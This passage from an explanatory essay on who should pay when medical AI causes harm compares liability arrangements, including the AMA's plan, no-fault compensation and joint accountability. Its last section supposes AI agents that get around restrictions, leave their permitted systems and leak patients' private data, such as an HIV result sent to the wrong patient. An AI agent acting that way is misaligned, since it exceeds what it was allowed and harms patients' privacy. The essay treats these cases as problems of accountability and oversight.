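Protecting doctors from liability is easiest to justify in a one-way design, where they have little control over the tool. But if the law protected doctors only in that design, hospitals would have a reason to keep patients out of the exchange. Protecting them equally in both designs would remove that reason but would not give anyone a legal incentive to include the patient. A better rule might protect doctors from liability for a tool's hidden errors in either design, provided they had discussed the options with the patient whenever the choice depended on the patient's values.

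The plan covers less when a patient consults a chatbot at home, because no physician or hospital has chosen the tool and only the developer's duties could apply. Pennic reports that doctors support patients using AI for basic medication and general health questions.

### Other ways to divide the cost

One alternative is to protect clinicians who reasonably rely on a certified system. The developer would no longer decide what counts as proper use, but someone would have to certify the systems. The FDA oversees only software that meets the definition of a medical device, and Bettelheim reports that the agency is still considering whether it needs a new framework for AI. In August it published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A software update could make even a thorough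 assessment out of date.

Protection like the AMA's could also encourage doctors to defer to AI. Based on the mock jurors' verdicts on the missed brain bleed, a doctor was legally safer following the AI unless the doctor was at least 59% sure it was wrong. If a new law reduced the chance of losing the case after following a wrong AI from 50% to 10%, and changed nothing else, that threshold would rise to about 88%. With complete protection, following the AI would always be legally safer.

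The AMA has listed liability for the "non-use" of AI among its concerns, so it has reason to want protection for doctors both when they use AI and when they don't. A law that protected doctors who overrule an AI for a good, documented reason would reduce the pressure on them to defer to it.

Another option is to keep clinicians fully liable. Patients would know whom to sue, and doctors would have a strong reason to check what an AI tells them. This would work well for the missed preference but badly for the hidden defect, which doctors could not find by checking in the consulting room. The AMA argues that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The rise in physicians' use of AI from 38% to 81% suggests that many have overcome their hesitation, but the survey covers all professional use, and doctors may feel differently about an AI that recommends treatment.

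No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without anyone having to prove carelessness. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries caused by medical treatment, and in exchange patients generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. A similar tax on each use of medical AI could fund a scheme for the injuries it causes. If doctors used a tool a million times a year, and it caused 50 injuries costing an average of $200,000 each, the scheme would need $10 million a year, or $10 per use. Charging developers more if their tools injured more people would preserve their incentive to make the tools safer.

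The man with diabetes would benefit from such a scheme, because he would only have to show that the insulin caused his fall. The woman with cancer would probably receive nothing, since a scheme that paid for every expected burden of treatment would cost too much. A scheme limited to AI would also be hard to justify to a patient who had the same fall because a tired doctor prescribed too much insulin.

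Joint accountability keeps the doctor liable but makes others share the cost, as in the "Clinician responsibility plus" arrangement that Lawton and colleagues proposed in 2025. The rule for dividing that cost can affect how much the patient receives. If the man can collect the whole $400,000 from any one of the liable parties, they have to settle the shares among themselves. If each owes only its own share, as in Utah, and a developer responsible for 70% has gone bankrupt, he receives $120,000.

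| Arrangement | Who pays for the hidden defect | Who pays for the missed preference |
|---|---|---|
| The AMA's plan | Developer, and possibly a hospital that required the tool | Probably the doctor's insurer, if the claim succeeds |
| Protection for reliance on a certified tool | Developer, if the patient can prove the defect | Doctor's insurer, if the claim succeeds |
| Clinician fully liable | Doctor's insurer | Doctor's insurer, if the claim succeeds |
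| No-fault compensation | The scheme | Probably nobody |
| Joint accountability | Developer, doctor and perhaps hospital | Mainly the doctor, if the claim succeeds |

Until product liability law improves, joint accountability seems fairest to patients, as long as they can recover full damages from any one party. It is less fair to doctors, who would have to defend themselves against claims over defects they couldn't have found. The AMA's plan makes more sense once patients have a realistic chance of winning against developers.

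### The case against the plan

Lawyers who represent patients have good reason to object, because the plan would remove the defendant they find easiest to sue. A $100,000 claim may not be worth bringing if it requires experts to examine a model and its training data. Protecting physicians could therefore leave some patients with no claim a lawyer would accept, even when the developer was at fault and fully insured.

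Hospitals like some parts of the plan. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. But if opacity excuses doctors, hospitals can reasonably ask why it doesn't excuse them too. The best reply is that a hospital chose the tool, could have demanded test results before signing the contract, and can count errors across thousands of patients.

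Developers can argue that they don't control how busy doctors use their products, and that compulsory insurance would favour large companies over startups. Some legislators are sympathetic. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would have moved liability in nearly the opposite direction by protecting AI developers from some claims if they published information about their models and a professional used the product. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to assessing generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk, but less monitoring would make hidden defects harder to find.

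The AMA represents physicians, and its plan would reduce their liability. It also wants them to stay in charge. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a policy that requires AI tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. A critic could say that physicians want to keep their authority while shifting liability to others.

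The two positions are compatible up to a point. A surgeon chooses an artificial hip and remains in charge of the operation, but the manufacturer is responsible if the hip breaks because of a defect. Unlike a hip, though, an AI gives advice, which usually does no harm until a doctor accepts it. The AMA also wants decision support tools to give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". If developers succeed, physicians will have less excuse for missing an error.

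### Who is responsible for AI agents

The plan is hardest to apply to AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. He said that in most states, health care providers are still liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Health systems are particularly afraid that an agent will leave the computer systems it is supposed to work in and expose patients' private information.

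By contrast, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are coming to hold companies responsible for the behaviour of the AI they design, train and deploy. The two accounts may not conflict, because a hospital can be the deployer. Hilbert added that proving fault inside an opaque model is difficult, as is dividing responsibility when several parties built it.

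Suppose a hospital's AI agent for following up blood tests sends one patient's HIV result to another patient. No physician used the agent in the ordinary sense, so protection for physicians who use tools as intended doesn't help decide who should pay. The principle of the best-placed party is more useful. The hospital should be liable if it gave the agent access to records the agent didn't need, and the developer should be liable if the agent got around a restriction that the hospital had set up properly.

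To tell these cases apart, investigators would need records of the agent's permissions, its actions and the model version that was running. The hospital may hold the record of permissions, while the AI company may hold the record of the model version. A contract that divides liability for agents therefore also has to require both sides to keep these records and share them after an injury. It should also let the hospital stop the agent without waiting for the company's approval.
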